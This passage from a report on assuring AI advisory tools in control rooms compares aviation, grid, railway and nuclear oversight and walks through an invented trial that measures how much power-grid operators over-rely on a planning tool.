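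In the later of two assessments, safety and human factors were still somewhere between tolerable and acceptable, while responsibility and liability could have been unacceptable. One reason for the uncertainty was that controllers might rely too much on the assistant. Stroeve and colleagues recommended adding wrong sequences to future simulations to find out whether controllers detect them. They concluded that the assistant wasn't ready for testing in an operational environment.

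The cycle also helps companies decide what to do first. The hazard workshop took seven people one day, while the simulator work took eight people about 90 days. A company with a small research budget can therefore find many problems before it pays for a simulator trial.

Stroeve and colleagues expect the method to transfer most easily to other transport, such as railways and shipping. This expectation is reasonable but untested, as they have applied the method only to aviation and haven't compared it with others. The early steps are easy to adapt for GridOptions. The varying conditions could include an old forecast, a power station that departs from its schedule, and a maintenance crew that prevents operators from using a switch. A critical scenario could combine all three on a windy afternoon. The assessment in step 5 is harder to transfer because it may require a simulator that reproduces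 all the information an operator would use to discover the problem.

### What nuclear regulators ask for

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators ask developers to consider both the consequences of the AI failing and how much autonomy it has. They also ask developers to keep using established safety and security engineering, account for human and organisational factors, manage the AI throughout its life and document the argument that it is safe.

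This approach is close to EASA's, but the principles are much less detailed and aren't legal requirements. They leave the developer and regulator to agree on how many wrong recommendations operators may accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since published a contractor's review of where its existing rules and guidance may not fit AI. The review is sensible preparation for new guidance, but a company can't use a list of gaps to show that its tool is acceptable.

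Nuclear operators follow written procedures closely, so developers have a better standard for judging advice than in many other control rooms. For example, an AI tool might identify a fault and recommend the matching procedure. Researchers can insert a wrong recommendation and see whether operators notice that the plant's instruments don't support it. The software itself needs to be wrong, because a trial that only introduces a plant fault will have the weakness that Wickens and colleagues identified in an earlier nuclear experiment.

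### The four sectors compared

The table describes typical cases. Each sector has exceptions, and some of the differences between countries are large.

| | Air traffic control | Power grids | Railways | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to decide** | Usually minutes, sometimes seconds | Up to a day for planning, minutes for a sudden overload | Usually minutes | Often tens of minutes, because automatic systems handle the fastest faults |
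| **Cost of a wrong action** | Loss of separation or, at worst, a collision | Damaged equipment or a blackout | Usually delay, but possibly a collision when normal protection isn't available | Usually lost production but, at worst, a radioactive release |
| **Whether operators can undo it** | Only while there is time and space to move the aircraft | Usually, unless failures have begun to spread | Usually, until a train has passed the junction | Often, but not after damage to the fuel |
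| **Operator licensing** | Official licence with a detailed syllabus | In the EU, companies train and certify their own staff | Companies usually assess signallers' competence | Regulator certifies operators in the US and Canada; companies authorise them in the UK |
| **Simulators** | Realistic and widely used for training | Training simulators exist, but open research simulators omit much of the job | Signalling simulators exist, but open research simulators are much simpler | Full replicas of control rooms |
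| **Regulator's powers** | Can review changes and require certified equipment | Regulators rarely approve individual control-room tools | Authorises railway companies and supervises their safety management | Can impose licence conditions and require approval for important changes |

Railways have interlocking, which prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. If an AI tool recommends sending two trains onto the same section of track, the interlocking should block the route. A bad recommendation about which train goes first will usually cause a delay. Air traffic controllers have no equivalent system that blocks an unsafe clearance before they say it to a pilot. However, signallers sometimes have to authorise trains verbally when equipment fails, and a tool that advises them in those situations needs evidence closer to the standard for aviation.

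### Which steps carry over

Every sector can define the tool's task and the operator's role in much the same way. The same basic measures of reliance also apply, as does the comparison with people working without the tool. An assurance case can have the same structure in every sector, provided evidence from that sector supports each claim.

The framework's limits have to change for power grids. A grid operator planning tomorrow's switching may have an hour to examine several options, while an air traffic controller may have less than a minute to judge a heading. The grid operator can therefore use a more detailed explanation, but the extra time helps only if she has independent information to check. If she spends the hour comparing three plans based on the same wrong forecast, she may just become more confident in a bad plan.

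Monitoring also needs new limits for tools that give much less advice than the invented air traffic adviser, which gave 500 advisories a day. Suppose a grid tool supports one decision a day and is wrong 5% of the time. Operators would see about 9 wrong recommendations in six months. If the company investigated when operators accepted at least 5 of the 9, it would have a 2% chance of a false alarm when over-reliance was 20%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. The earlier rule for the air traffic adviser had about a 90% chance of detecting the same rise in 30 days. A grid company shouldn't wait six months to find a problem, so it needs regular simulator tests as well as service records.

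Machine Basic Training, the exam that NATS adapted for AI agents, is much harder to transfer. It depends on a syllabus, agreed exercises and instructors who can recognise poor work. American nuclear regulators come closest to providing these, since they have a detailed catalogue of what operators must know and require simulator exams. A developer could adapt some of those exercises to test an AI adviser, although each plant has its own equipment and procedures.

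Grid companies have a more difficult starting point. EU rules require them to train and certify the staff who run the grid, but leave them to develop their own programmes. Koster reports that TenneT trains operators internally because no outside education provides the necessary knowledge and skills. If an exam is based on one company's habits, a good plan might be marked wrong just because that company's instructors prefer another. Several companies would have to agree on a set of cases and have instructors grade them independently before a result meant much outside the company that wrote the exam. Railway companies that train signallers internally would face a similar problem.

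A test with operators also fails if the simulator leaves out the evidence that would expose the tool's mistake. Flatland can test whether software finds efficient routes for trains, and Grid2Op can test whether it keeps power lines within their limits. But the operators Koster observed also used phone calls, maintenance schedules, market forecasts and the weather. If the simulator includes none of these, a trial may make operators look careless for missing an error they would have found at work. A trial may also make operators look more careful than they would be at work, because with only one screen to watch they have more time to check the advice.

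### Testing over-reliance in a grid control room

The following trial and its results are invented. A company wants to test a tool like GridOptions with its eight senior operators. The researchers use recordings of days when the grid was congested and ask each operator to plan the next few hours. Operators have their normal screens and can phone colleagues who play power station staff and maintenance crews.

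For the trial, a plan is wrong if it would leave any line overloaded after one component fails, or break the limits for voltage or grounding. Engineers check this using the power flows the company measured on the day, not the forecast the tool used.

Because the tool offers several plans, the researchers plant two kinds of error. In some cases, one of the three plans is unsafe because it causes a voltage problem. They list that plan first, so an operator who always takes the top plan will choose it. In other cases, a power station is producing 70 megawatts although its scheduled output is zero, as in the incident Koster observed. All three plans are then unsafe, and the operator should reject them and correct the forecast. Another screen shows the station's live output, so an alert operator can find the mistake.

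Each operator works on 20 cases with the tool, of which 14 have sound plans, 3 have one unsafe plan and 3 have a wrong forecast. They also plan 20 similar cases without the tool, in a varied order. At 15 minutes per case, the 40 cases take ten hours per operator, which the company can spread over several training days.

| Planted error | Unsafe plan chosen with the tool | Unsafe plan made without the tool |
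|---|---|---|
| One of the three plans causes a voltage problem | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| The forecast is wrong, so all three plans are unsafe | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Overall, operators with the tool accepted an unsafe plan in 18 of the 48 cases, or 37.5%. The most useful result, which this average obscures, is that operators were good at rejecting one bad plan among three, but having a choice of plans gave them little protection from a bad forecast. They also rejected all three plans in 11 of the 112 sound cases, so under-reliance was about 10%. The company could have software compare the forecast with live readings and mark every plan as out of date when they differ too much. This would probably be a better remedy than a general warning to distrust the tool.

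The difference between 15 and 10 unsafe plans could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't establish that the tool makes operators worse at noticing a bad forecast. The trial's estimate of 62.5% is also imprecise. Even if the company only wants to know about these eight operators, the 95% interval is as wide as about 43% to 82%. To predict how future operators will behave, the company also has to allow for differences between people, which widens the interval to about 38% to 87% with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier.

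When every operator is tested, however, showing each one more wrong forecasts can make the estimate for the current workforce much more precise. More errors per person helped little in the trial with 20 air traffic controllers because they represented a larger workforce. If each operator saw 12 wrong forecasts instead of 3, the margin of error for the group would shrink from about 19 percentage points to 10. The company should spread these cases over a year of training so that operators don't come to expect them.

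The trial should continue after the operator selects a plan. Before anyone changes the connections, the operator tests the plan again on the live grid, as Koster observed. Suppose this check catches 12 of the 15 unsafe plans based on a wrong forecast. Then 3 of the 24 errors, or 12.5%, reach the grid. The check is valuable because it uses live measurements instead of the forecast that misled the tool.

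The earlier mistakes can still do harm despite the live check, because in 5 of the 12 cases operators might discover the problem too late to arrange redispatch and have to give up some of the grid's backup capacity. The company should therefore set one limit for unsafe plans that reach the grid and another for plans that operators catch too late to fix without reducing security. It also has to repeat the trial if it starts using the tool for sudden overloads, because operators will then have much less time for the live check.
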